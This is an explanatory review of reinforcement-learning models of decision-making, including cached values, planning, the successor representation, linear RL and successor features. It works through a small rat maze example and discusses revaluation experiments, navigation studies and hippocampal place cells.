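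Goal-directed control also seems to have separable parts. *A role for medial prefrontal dopaminergic innervation* describes rats that had lost the dopamine supply to their prelimbic cortex. They passed one test of goal-directed control, pressing a lever less when the outcome lost value, but failed another because they did not adjust when the connection between pressing and reward changed.

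## Three ways to compute the value of an action

Damaging a brain region can show that habits or goal-directed actions depend on it, but not what the region computes. Reinforcement learning offers several candidate computations. They differ in what an animal stores as it learns and how much it works out when it chooses. These differences determine which changes the animal can adjust to without further practice.

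A small maze is enough to compare the three methods. A rat starts at a junction. If it turns left, it enters room A, whose only exit leads to box C. If it turns right, it enters room B, whose only exit leads to box D. The food in C is worth 10 to the rat and the food in D is worth 6. There is no other reward, and a run ends when the rat reaches a box. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and turning right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 4.86.

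With enough training, all three methods produce these values, and the rat turns left. Their values differ after the food or the layout changes.

### Stored values

In model-free learning, an animal learns the long-run value of its actions from the rewards it experiences, without representing what leads to what. The standard algorithm is temporal-difference learning. Each time the rat moves, it compares its stored estimate with a slightly better informed one:

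δ = *R*(*s*) + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + αδ

Here *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, and the arrow means the right-hand side replaces the left. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity δ is a reward prediction error. Unlike the simple version in the previous section, it also includes the reward the rat expects later, so entering room A can produce an error before the rat reaches any food.

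Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. On the first run to the left, only the estimate for C changes, from 0 to 5. On the second run, the estimate for A rises to 2.25 because the estimate for C is now above zero. The estimate for turning left stays at zero until the third run, when it rises to about 1.01. After many runs, the estimates settle at 10 for C, 9 for A and 8.1 for turning left.

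The 8.1 is a cached value, a stored estimate that the rat looks up when it chooses. It contains no information about which box the reward comes from.

The experimenter now puts the rat directly into C and pairs the food with illness until the rat's estimate for C falls to zero. The rat has not turned left or passed through A since, so its estimates for these are still 8.1 and 9, and it turns left when it is back at the junction. This first run does not change the 8.1, because the rat updates it using the estimate for A, which is still 9 at that point. With α at 0.5, the estimate for turning left falls to 6.08 on the second run and 4.05 on the third. The rat starts turning right only after the third run.

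Adams's rats behaved in much this way in his 1980 experiment, pressing less for the devalued pellets only once they were earning them again.

Looking one step ahead would not solve the problem. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated agent that considered where each move would take it and then looked up the stored value of that place. In the small maze, such an agent would predict that turning left leads to A, look up the outdated value of 9, and still turn left.

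### Planning from a model

In model-based learning, the rat stores the transition probabilities *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) and the reward in each place. When it has to choose, it combines them with the Bellman equation:

*V*\*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + γ max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*\*(*s*′)

*V*\*(*s*) is the value of state *s* if the agent makes the best choice at every later step. The sum averages over the states an action might lead to, and "max" picks the action with the highest average.

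When the value of C drops to 0, the rat can work backwards from the boxes. A is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, and turning left is also worth 0. D is still worth 6, so B is worth 5.4 and turning right is worth 4.86. The rat therefore turns right on its first run. It can adjust just as quickly to a new layout. If C is worth 10 again but A now leads to D and B leads to C, the same calculation gives 4.86 for left and 8.1 for right.

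Russek and colleagues stress that this is a difference in kind, not in speed of learning. However fast it learns, an agent with cached values generally has to travel from the choice point to the changed place before it can adjust its choice.

Planning is easy here because there are only two routes. If every place offered *b* options and the rat looked *d* steps ahead, it would have *b*<sup>*d*</sup> routes to consider. Two options at each step give 1,024 routes of 10 steps and over a million of 20 steps. Three options give about 3.5 billion routes of 20 steps. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) describes the same exponential growth in a different theory of action, and mentions evaluating fewer future steps as one way to limit it.

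When many routes pass through the same places, or states, a planner can save work by computing the value of each state once and reusing it. But it must then update the values of all the states repeatedly until they stop changing, and realistic problems can have an enormous number of states. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, trace the difficulty to the "max" in the Bellman equation. The best choice now depends on the best choice at the next junction, which depends on the one after that, so the planner cannot work out any of these choices separately.

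An agent can also stop searching after a few steps and use cached values for everything after that. Its planning depth is the number of steps it searches. Russek and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes look one step ahead and then rely on cached values, although they can also plan further.

Distant goals are difficult for both methods. AIhub's *the successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) describes this difficulty as arising during training for cached values and at the time of use for a model. Errors can also build up at these two times. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets 20 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time. Temporal-difference learning can build up errors during training, because it bases each estimate on another estimate that may be wrong.

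### The successor representation

An agent could instead make long-range predictions during training of the places it will visit, rather than the reward it will receive. Dayan (1993) proposed this method, the successor representation, in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. He argued that an agent should represent two states as similar to the extent that similar states follow them, and showed how temporal-difference learning could produce such representations in a navigation task.

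The representation is a table, *M*, of expected discounted visits to each state:

*M*(*s*, *s*′) = E[ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> 1(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> = *s*′) ], where *s*<sub>0</sub> = *s*.

The term 1(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> = *s*′) equals 1 if the agent is in *s*′ after *t* steps and 0 otherwise. The rat has to compare two turns at the junction, so each turn has its own row and column below.

| Starting from | Left turn | Right turn | A | B | C | D |
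|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Right turn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These are discounted counts rather than probabilities, so they can exceed 1. If the rat stayed in C forever, the entry for C in its own row would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

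To get the value of a turn, the rat multiplies each entry in its row by the current reward in that place and adds up the results. For turning left this gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and for turning right 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. Written for all rows at once, this is

*V* = *MR*,

where *R* is the list of rewards and *V* the list of values.

Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, gives a short derivation. Let *T* be the table of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's usual policy. The reward that the agent expects after one step is *TR*, after two steps *T*²*R*, and so on, so

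*V* = *R* + γ*TR* + γ²*T*²*R* + … = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …)*R*.

*I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series in brackets behaves like the ordinary series 1 + *x* + *x*² + … = 1/(1 − *x*), which gives

*M* = (*I* − γ*T*)<sup>−1</sup>.

In the small maze the series stops after γ²*T*², because every run ends within two steps.

Some researchers start counting from the next state instead of the present one, as in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025). Under this definition the two turns would be worth 9 and 5.4, but the rat would make the same choice.

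An agent does not need to know *T* to learn *M*. It can use a temporal-difference rule that updates a whole row at a time:

*M*(*s*, ·) ← *M*(*s*, ·) + α[ **1**<sub>*s*</sub> + γ*M*(*s*′, ·) − *M*(*s*, ·) ],

where *M*(*s*, ·) is the row for state *s* and **1**<sub>*s*</sub> is a row of zeros with a 1 in the place for *s*. Suppose each row starts with only the 1 for its own state, and α is 0.5. After one run to the left, the row for the left turn has 0.45 for A, and the row for A has 0.45 for C. After a second run, the row for the left turn also has about 0.20 for C. The entries move towards the ones in the table as the runs continue.

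Reward does not appear in this rule, so a rat can learn *M* while wandering an empty maze, which could explain latent learning. Russek and colleagues simulated this with an agent that took 25,000 steps around a grid of 100 locations, some blocked by walls. The agent then learned about a reward only by starting at the rewarded location. Its values immediately favoured the shortest path from the start location to the reward. The agent with cached values and one step of look-ahead had learned nothing about how to reach the reward.

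The rat can handle devaluation just as easily. When C becomes worthless, the rat replaces the 10 in *R* with 0, so turning left is now worth 0.81 × 0 = 0. The entry of 0.81 is still correct, because turning left still leads to C. The rat turns right without searching through any routes.

Storing *M* takes more memory than storing a list of cached values. With *n* states, *M* has *n*² entries, so a grid of 100 locations needs 10,000 numbers instead of 100. If each location has four possible moves and every move has its own row and column, *M* has 160,000 entries.

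Russek and colleagues also looked for a way to get flexible behaviour from circuits that learn from dopamine. In their version, the agent learns a weight for each place from the same prediction error δ as in model-free learning, and these weights match the rewards once learning is complete. Similar circuits with different inputs could then produce both cached values and successor-based values. Russek and colleagues suggest that the dorsolateral striatum learns values from the animal's current state, and the dorsomedial striatum learns them from *M*. This would explain why rats remain sensitive to devaluation after dorsolateral damage but not after dorsomedial damage. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the brain stores anything like *M*.

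### Changes in the layout

*M* can itself go out of date. Suppose C is worth 10 again, but the experimenter has changed the exits so that A now leads to D and B leads to C. The rat learns this on runs that begin in A or B, never at the junction. Changing which states lead to which is called transition revaluation, whereas making C worthless is reward revaluation.

The rat's rows for A and B become correct, with 0.9 for D in A's row and 0.9 for C in B's. But the learning rule updates only the row of the state that the rat is leaving, and the rat has not left the junction. The row for turning left still has 0.81 for C, so the old *M* still gives 8.1 for left and 4.86 for right. The correct values are 4.86 for left and 8.1 for right. The rat therefore turns left and gets the food worth 6.

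The rat's stored predictions now contradict one another. According to *M*, turning left leads to A and A leads to D, but turning left still leads to C. A planner would combine the first two predictions, which are correct, while the rat uses the third, which is outdated.

Experience corrects the error slowly. With α at 0.5, the value of turning left falls from 8.1 to 6.48 after one run, then to 5.67 and 5.27. It approaches but never falls below 4.86, which is also the outdated value of turning right. A rat that always chose the action with the higher value would therefore keep turning left. It can discover that turning right is now better only if it occasionally turns right for some other reason, such as curiosity.

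This failure depends on giving each turn its own row. If the rat stored rows only for places and looked one step ahead, it would see that turning left leads to A and use A's corrected row. With a longer corridor, the rat would make the error again. In Russek and colleagues' simulation, the agent looked one step ahead and learned about a new barrier by repeatedly starting right next to it. When it returned to the original starting point, it still preferred the blocked route because the rows for the locations in between had not changed.

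In the degradation and omission tests described earlier, by contrast, the animal experiences the new rule while performing the action, so even a model-free learner can acquire new values. Russek and colleagues think the puzzle in such experiments is why animals ever fail to adjust.

### The policy behind *M*

Changes in reward can also defeat *M*, because it describes where the agent tends to go, not everywhere it could go. The one-step probabilities in *T* include the agent's own choices:

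*T*(*s*, *s*′) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a* | *s*) *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

In the original maze this made no difference, because A and B had only one exit each. Suppose B has a second exit, to an empty box E. The rat explored E early in training but has long since learned to go from B to D. Its row for turning right therefore has 0.81 for D and almost 0 for E. The experimenter now puts food worth 12 in E and places the rat there to find it.

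Turning right is now worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, more than the 8.1 for turning left. But *M* still gives 4.86 for right, because it still reflects the rat's old choice of D, so the rat turns left. If the rat started in B, it could compare the two boxes and choose E, but *M* does not include this change of choice at the junction. Russek and colleagues call this kind of problem policy revaluation.

Learning *M* from random wandering would help only in some cases. If the rat had used each exit from B half the time, the row for turning right would have 0.405 for both D and E. Turning right would appear to be worth 0.405 × 6 + 0.405 × 12 = 7.29, still less than 8.1. If the food in E were worth 20, the same row would give 10.53 and the rat would choose correctly. Piray and Daw note that for any fixed policy, including a random one, one can construct a problem in which the *M* learned under that policy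 leads to the wrong choice.

*M* is therefore useful after a change only if the new best policy is similar enough to the old one. For this reason, *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes behaviour based on *M* as not fully goal-directed. An animal that uses *M* could pass a standard devaluation test and still rely on old predictions about where its actions lead.

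### Recomputing *M* or updating it by replay

An agent can keep *M* up to date by storing the one-step table *T* and recomputing *M* before each choice. After the exits change, *T* includes the new connections from A and B, and the row for turning left in (*I* − γ*T*)<sup>−1</sup> has 0.81 for D. This gives the correct values, 4.86 for left and 8.1 for right. Russek and colleagues found that such an agent could also find its way around a barrier.

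The calculation takes more work than looking up a stored row, but an agent could do it without explicitly inverting a matrix. It could activate a unit for its current location and let activity spread to connected units, with each step adding another term of the series *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + ….

Recomputing *M* does not help with the food in E, because *T* still includes the old habit of going from B to D. The agent could use the new values to improve its policy, recompute *M* for that policy, and repeat until nothing changed. But this requires much of the computation that *M* was meant to avoid. Russek and colleagues also assume that the brain predicts states before it combines them with reward, so it could not use current rewards to choose a new policy while computing *M*.

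In their third algorithm, the agent stores individual experiences, such as "turned left, arrived in A", and replays them between choices, updating *M* as if they were happening again. Richard Sutton's earlier Dyna method uses replay in the same way to update cached values.

Suppose the rat has learned about the new exits but has not returned to the junction. If α is 0.5, replaying "turned left, arrived in A" moves the row for the left turn halfway towards what A's corrected row implies. After one replay of each turn, both turns have a value of 6.48. After two replays of each, turning right is worth 7.29 and turning left 5.67, so the rat will choose correctly without another run.

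Replay can also correct for an old policy. When the agent replays entering B, it uses the action that now looks best there instead of the one it took at the time. If E contains food worth 12, the entry for E in the row for turning right increases. In Russek and colleagues' simulation, 10,000 replayed samples were enough to solve their policy revaluation task.

With too little replay, the agent can still handle reward revaluation but not transition or policy revaluation, whereas an agent that replays experiences only to update cached values fails all three. Interrupting replay could therefore help distinguish these explanations. The brain seems to replay experiences, since sequences of activity in the hippocampus recur during rest and sleep. But replay cannot easily evaluate a completely new option. Russek and colleagues give the example of tea-flavoured jelly, whose value a person can judge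 from general knowledge without having tried it.

*M* can also reduce the computation needed for planning. Rangarajan and Rao grouped places with similar successors, which divided a 9 × 9 grid into its five rooms. An agent could then plan a route between rooms and work out the individual steps within each one.

### Linear reinforcement learning

Piray and Daw tackle the dependence on policy more directly. In their model, which they call linear reinforcement learning, the agent has a default policy π<sub>*d*</sub> and pays a cost for departing from it:

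gain = *R*(*s*) − λ KL(π ‖ π<sub>*d*</sub>), where KL(π ‖ π<sub>*d*</sub>) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a* | *s*) log[ π(*a* | *s*) / π<sub>*d*</sub>(*a* | *s*) ].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the chosen policy differs from the default, and is zero if they are the same. The constant λ sets how much the penalty for differing matters compared with reward. If the default gives an action a 50% probability, always choosing that action carries a penalty of 0.69λ. If the default gives it 10%, the penalty is 2.3λ.

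This replaces the "max" in the Bellman equation with a smoother function. Leaving aside the cost of each step, the value of room B is

λ log Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> π<sub>*d*</sub>(*s*′ | B) exp(*v*(*s*′)/λ),

where *v* is the value of each box. If B leads to D and E, worth 6 and 12, the default gives each exit a probability of one half, and λ is 1, then B is worth about 11.3. This is close to the better box, whereas an *M* learned from random choices would use the average of 9. Room A leads only to C, worth 10. The agent therefore favours turning right, which ordinary *M* failed to do.

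The model also replaces the discount factor with a cost for each step. Its equations are linear in exp(*v*/λ), so the agent can compute all its values at once:

exp(*v*/λ) = *M*<sub>*d*</sub>*P* exp(*r*/λ).

Here *r* is the list of rewards at the goals, and *P* contains the probabilities of stepping from each non-goal place directly into a goal under the default policy. *M*<sub>*d*</sub> is the default representation, which resembles *M* but describes the default policy and includes the penalties for moving. Because the agent can depart from the default policy, it can keep using the same *M*<sub>*d*</sub> after its goals change.

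In the small maze, the new connections from A and B lead straight into boxes, so the agent has to change only *P*. A barrier in the middle of a route changes *M*<sub>*d*</sub>, but the agent can add a correction based on the few places whose connections have changed instead of recalculating the whole table. Piray and Daw point out that a similar correction works for ordinary *M* but does not fix the outdated policy.

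They tested the model on a tree of choices seven levels deep, with random costs between 0 and 10 at each state. Its average cost over 100 simulations was close to the lowest possible. They also compared the model with planners that searched one to six levels deep and used exact average values for the rest of the tree. In a 10 × 10 maze, the model found the shortest route between every pair of locations.

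The default policy also produces habits of varying strength. Suppose λ is 1 and the default at the original junction is to turn each way half the time. The agent turns left 98% of the time, since C is worth 4 more than D. If long practice has moved the default to 90% left and the experimenter then swaps the food in the two boxes, the agent turns left only 14% of the time. With λ at 4, the penalty for departing from the default is larger, and the agent still turns left 77% of the time.

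Such a bias can be useful. In one of Piray and Daw's simulations, an agent trained 1,000 times to reach a goal did better than an agent with no preference when the goal moved within the same room. When the goal moved to another room, the trained agent did worse because it tended to enter the old room first.

A small λ brings the model closer to ideal planning, but the agent has to multiply very large numbers by very small ones. With a reward of 10 and λ at 0.1, for example, exp(*r*/λ) is about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup>. A brain or computer with limited precision could not do this reliably in every situation.

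The model also assumes that the agent can control where each action leads. Piray and Daw extend it approximately to actions with uncertain results, but the extended model can overestimate a state's value. In one example, both actions in a state lead to +10 or −10 with equal probability. The average is zero, but the model values the state as if the agent could choose the +10, so it sends the agent there when another state would be better.

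### Successor features

A separate entry for every place becomes impractical in a large environment. Successor features replace places with a smaller set of properties. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) sets out the basic assumption, which is that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

reward = φ<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + …

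Each φ is a feature of what happens at a step, and each weight *w* is how much the agent currently values that feature. For each action, the agent stores ψ, the expected discounted total of each feature, and multiplies ψ by the current weights to get the action's value. According to *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022), any temporal-difference algorithm can learn ψ.

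Suppose the food in C is sweet and the food in D is salty. For sweet and salty food, in that order, turning left has ψ = (8.1, 0) and turning right has ψ = (0, 4.86). If the rat eats sweet food until it no longer wants any, the weight on sweetness falls to zero and so does the value of turning left. But if the experimenter empties C while the rat is still hungry, these weights cannot represent the change, and the rat has to learn new predictions.

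The choice of features determines how flexible the agent is. ψ is the same as *M* if every state has its own feature, and is an ordinary cached value if reward is the only feature. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends Dayan's idea to continuous environments, where an agent could not list every state.

An animal might need only one feature for each type of reward. Millidge, Song and colleagues propose in *Reward Bases* (2024) that animals store a separate cached value for each type, such as food or water, and weight these values by their current needs. In their 6 × 6 grid with three types of reward, this takes 108 numbers, whereas *M* would take 1,296. They argue that the mechanism for adjusting behaviour to bodily needs is probably simple, since even fruit flies, which have no cortex, can do it.

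This weakens the link between devaluation tests and planning. An animal with separate cached values for sweet and salty food would stop turning left after eating its fill of sweet food, even if it had no model of the maze. Cached values could explain the experiments with grain and sucrose pellets only if the animal had a separate value for each food.

Successor features still depend on the policy under which the agent learned them. An agent can reduce this problem by storing features for several policies. When its goals change, it computes the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value, a method called generalised policy improvement. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains that the resulting policy is at least as good as any of the stored ones.

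If the rat has stored one policy that goes from B to D and another that goes from B to E, and has a feature that captures what is in E, it can find the value of 9.72 for turning right when E contains food worth 12. It cannot find this value if none of its policies visits E. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees still hold when the features cannot describe the new reward exactly. But the predictions for all these policies are based on the old layout, so storing more policies does not help when A and B swap exits.

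### Comparing the methods

The table shows whether each method lets the rat choose correctly on its first return to the junction, after it has learned about a change only at the place where it happened.

| Method | C becomes worthless | A and B swap exits | E gains food worth 12 | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | No | No | No | Needs new runs from the junction |
| Planning from a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Search grows quickly with depth and number of options |
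| *M* learned from experience | Yes | No | No | Stores *n*² entries for *n* states |
| *M* recomputed from *T* | Yes | Yes | No | More work before each choice |
| *M* updated by replay | Yes | With enough replay | With enough replay | Needs stored experiences and time between choices |
| Linear reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, if λ is small enough | Bias towards the default, and errors when outcomes are uncertain |
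| Separate cached values for each reward type | If the food in C has its own value | No | No | Cannot tell apart places with the same type of reward |
| Successor features with several policies | If the features distinguish the food in C | No | If a stored policy visits E and the features capture its food | Stores a set of predictions for each policy |

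## Evidence for the successor representation in people and animals

An agent that relies on an *M* learned from experience should adjust to a changed reward but not to a changed layout. A planner should adjust to both, and an agent with only cached values should adjust to neither. Researchers have looked for these differences in people's choices, and have compared *M* with the routes that rats and people take through mazes and with the activity of hippocampal cells.

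### Changed rewards and changed transitions

The best-known experiments are in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017). In the learning phase, people saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. If the sequence 1, 3, 5 led to 10 points and the sequence 2, 4, 6 led to 1 point, people should prefer to start from picture 1.

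In the relearning phase, the sequences began with picture 3 or 4, so people learned about a change without seeing pictures 1 and 2. In the reward revaluation condition, the change was a swap of the rewards for pictures 5 and 6. In the transition revaluation condition, the rewards stayed the same, but picture 3 now led to picture 6 and picture 4 to picture 5. In the test phase, people again chose between pictures 1 and 2, and picture 2 was now the better start in both conditions.

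Someone using *M* would get only the first condition right, because the row for picture 1 would still contain picture 5 after the transitions had changed.

Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) report in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* that people did well above chance but far from perfectly in both conditions, and slightly better after a change in reward. A mixture of planning and cached values cannot easily produce this small difference. The invented percentages below show how often a person would choose correctly if each method controlled a share of the choices.

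| Share of choices | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% planning, 50% cached values | 50% | 50% |
| 50% planning, 50% *M* | 100% | 50% |
| 50% planning, 10% *M*, 40% cached values | 60% | 50% |

People's success after a change in transitions suggests that they did some planning, and their greater success after a change in reward suggests that they also used *M*. A slight difference between the two could mean that people used *M* for few of their choices. But they may also have replayed the sequences in their heads and partly corrected *M*, which would make the difference smaller without reducing their reliance on it.

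A planner could also show this difference if it learned about rewards faster than about transitions. Policy revaluation, in which a new reward appears in a place people have learned to avoid, helps rule this out. A planner that is slow to learn transitions should do well, whereas someone using *M* should fail. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues' participants had difficulty with both policy and transition revaluation, which favours *M* combined with some planning.

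### A larger experiment

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) extended the task in a preregistered online experiment with 520 drinkers, half of them at high risk of alcohol problems. Participants searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash or a virtual bar for their favourite drink. Each environment had 10 states and four paths.

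Participants had 24 learning trials, and in the first four they had to take each path once. They then had nine relearning trials that started partway along the paths, and five test trials from the original start. The test trials ended before participants could find out whether they had chosen well. To measure how often people switched by mistake, the experiment included a control condition in which a new reward did not change the best path.

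Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the odds of switching to the new best path were about 1,190 times higher after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation. The statistical model estimates this ratio for an individual, and it can become enormous when people switch on nearly all trials or hardly any. After transition revaluation, these participants switched no more often than in the control condition. Across all 520 people, the odds were 25 times higher after reward revaluation, and participants had some success in switching after transition revaluation.

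The policy revaluation result differed from the 2017 result. People adjusted about as well to a reward in a neglected place as to an ordinary change in reward (*p* = 0.20 for the difference across all participants). An *M* based on their own choices should have failed here. Musial and colleagues found no sign that participants had explored the neglected path often enough to keep it in *M*.

Two explanations fit the overall pattern:

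| Method | Changed reward | New reward in a neglected place | Changed transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Planning | Good | Good | Good |
| Planning, but slow to learn transitions | Good | Good | Poor |
| *M* based on the person's own choices | Good | Poor | Poor |
| *M* based on random choices | Good | Good in this task | Poor |
| Result in Musial and colleagues' experiment | Good | Good | Poor |

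Musial and colleagues favour an *M* based on random choices, which people could have formed during the four forced trials, when they took every path equally often. The best-fitting model combined a version of this *M*, reduced to a few goal states, with cached values. It scored 125.8 on average on a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better. A mixture of cached values and planning with slow learning of transitions scored 130.9. Planning through a changed layout should not have made people faster, but they responded in 552 milliseconds on average after transition revaluation, compared with 599 milliseconds after reward revaluation.

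This evidence is suggestive at best. Musial and colleagues proposed the random-choice *M* only after seeing the results. Their proposal also requires people to build an accurate map from one trip along each path, which the ordinary learning rule cannot do. The difference in fit is modest, and response times depend on more than the amount of planning. The experiment is strong evidence that people respond differently to changed rewards and changed transitions, but not that *M* causes the difference.

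### Alternative explanations

The picture task results rule out some forms of limited planning, such as looking one step ahead from picture 1 and then using the cached value of picture 3. Both kinds of relearning began at picture 3, so its cached value would fall in both. It would fall sooner after transition revaluation, because picture 6 already has the correct low value, whereas after reward revaluation the person must first learn that picture 5 is worth less. This kind of planner would therefore find changed transitions slightly easier than changed rewards, but people found changed rewards easier.

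A planner that learns transitions slowly is harder to rule out. Musial and colleagues suggest giving people more relearning trials. If a planner moves its estimate of a new transition's probability 10% of the way towards certainty on each visit, the estimate reaches 27% after three visits and 65% after ten, by which point the planner should begin to choose correctly. In a successor representation, the row of *M* for the starting state would stay wrong no matter how many relearning trials began further along the path.

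In the replay algorithm that Russek and colleagues proposed, *M* improves between experiences, so a quiet rest after relearning should help people adjust to changed transitions, and a demanding task during the rest should remove the benefit. Neither should matter much after a change in reward, when the old *M* is still correct. A planner that has seen too few of the new transitions would also gain little from resting. Limiting response time could also help distinguish replay from planning at the moment of choice, because it should hurt someone who plans then more than someone who has already corrected *M* through replay.

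Giallanza and colleagues explain the 2017 results without a separately learned *M*. Their model stores each experience as a separate memory of what the agent saw, the context and what followed. The context is a running blend of recent events and contexts retrieved from memory. When the agent sees a picture, it compares the picture and the current context with every stored memory and averages what followed, giving the closest matches the most weight.

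For example, someone deciding about a new dish in a restaurant would give most weight to similar dishes and restaurants. In the picture task, the agent keeps the old sequence when it learns a new one, so both can influence its choice. Giallanza and colleagues report that their simulations reproduce the effects of reward and transition revaluation. The same mechanisms reproduce results on how people divide experience into events and learn categories, which *M* was not designed to explain.

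The two theories may be more similar than they appear. The running context is closely related to the temporal context model, an older theory of memory. Mehrotra and Dubé (2023), in *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus*, point out that this model is mathematically similar to a set of successor representations with different discount factors. A context that carries traces of recent events contains some of the same information about which events follow which.

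Varying the context could help show whether people retrieve individual memories or use a stored *M*. If they retrieve individual memories, testing them in the same surroundings as relearning should help them recall the new sequence. A stored *M* predicts this benefit only if people keep a separate *M* for each context.

How an agent uses *M* also affects how well it adjusts to change. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods reveals effective biological use of the representation* simulated agents with one component that estimates values and another that selects actions. Partway through training, the reward and a punishment swapped places. Agents that used *M* only to estimate values adjusted fastest, and all 500 of their runs continued until they had reached the new reward at least 20 times. Among agents that used *M* only to select actions,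 148 of 500 runs ended before that point. Poor adjustment in such a task could therefore result from using *M* to select actions rather than from the limits of *M* itself.

### Routes through mazes

Navigation gives more opportunity to distinguish the algorithms than short picture sequences do. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) tested nine rats in a real maze and 18 people in a virtual copy. The maze was a 10 × 10 grid of removable sections with a hidden goal in a fixed place. After the rats and people had trained on the full grid, the experimenters removed sections to block the direct route. They used 25 layouts, with 10 trials on each from different starting points.

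Rats and people took similar routes. The time rats spent in different parts of the maze correlated with the time people spent there (r = 0.67). People generally reached the goal more often and more directly, although the rats did better on three of the layouts.

De Cothi and colleagues then moved three simulated agents along the routes that each rat or person had taken, and calculated how likely each agent was to make the same choices. The agent with *M* fit the choices best in 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The agent with cached values fit worst overall, and kept returning to the same area when a gap blocked its usual route.

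*M* explained choices better than planning did across individuals in both species, but its advantage on each trial was small. The log likelihood ratio was 538 for people and 225 for rats. If every person and rat completed 250 trials, *M* made the choices on a typical trial about 13% more likely than planning did for people, and about 11% more likely for rats.

People also behaved somewhat like planners in their first few trials on a new layout, which fits the mixture that Momennejad and colleagues proposed. But the planning agent searched everything it had learned about the layout for the best route, and early on it reached the goal more often than either species. A planner that looked only a few steps ahead, or forgot some of the gaps, might make mistakes more like people's.

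The maze is also a weaker test of *M* than transition revaluation, because the rats and people walked through each new layout ten times, so an agent with *M* had time to update its predictions by direct experience. The results show that *M* describes gradual adjustment well, but not that rats or people fail to combine a change they have met elsewhere with what they know about the starting point.

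### Latent learning and past movement

If animals store *M*, their knowledge of a maze should depend on how they moved while exploring it. An ideal planner that had learned every connection would perform the same whichever routes it had taken. Karn and Munn's rats, described earlier, did best when each unrewarded trial had ended at the future food site, which suggests that the route matters.

Menezes and colleagues describe a second example, in which rats had to find a platform hidden under water. Sutherland and Linggard first repeatedly exposed one group to the correct platform location, another to an incorrect location in the same pool, and a third to a pool in a different room. The first group learned fastest. The second was initially slower than the third, but quickly overtook it after finding the correct location. The second group seems to have learned something useful about the pool,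 along with a prediction that led them to the wrong place.

Menezes and colleagues simulated such experiments with a neural network that learned successor features. The network explored for 50 unrewarded trials, then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped most, as in the rats. This exploration produced a map in which many places predicted arrival at the goal, so a reward there immediately raised the value of the routes towards it. One-way doors in a simulated Tolman maze also made exploration more useful, because the agent could not retrace its steps.

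An earlier model based on replay reproduced the benefit of trials that ended at the goal, but not the smaller benefit of general exploration. Menezes and colleagues' model explains more of the results, but part of its success may come from an added assumption. To represent the time rats spent confined in the goal box, the simulation replayed extra transitions from the goal to itself in the conditions where exploration ended at a set place. These transitions raise the number of visits to the goal that the agent predicts, so any later reward there counts for more.

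The water maze result has another possible explanation. A platform is a relief to a swimming rat, so the misled rats may have gone first to where they remembered resting. A planner with that memory would do the same. A cleaner experiment would let rats explore every connection equally often but in different orders, with nothing attractive at the end, and then introduce food.

### Place cells in the hippocampus

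Each place cell in the hippocampus fires mainly when an animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. Place cells are usually thought to signal where the animal is, but on the predictive-map theory they also signal where it is going. Each cell stands for one location and fires according to how often the animal expects to visit it, with later visits counting less. The activity of all the cells together then corresponds to a row of *M*, and one cell's place field corresponds to a column.

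On a track where a rat always runs to the right, the cell for the fifth position should start firing before the rat gets there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its activity in positions one to five would be proportional to 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and would then drop to zero. Its place field should therefore have a tail towards the start of the track. In 2000, Mehta and others found that place fields that were roughly symmetrical when rats were new to a track became skewed backwards as the rats repeatedly ran in one direction.

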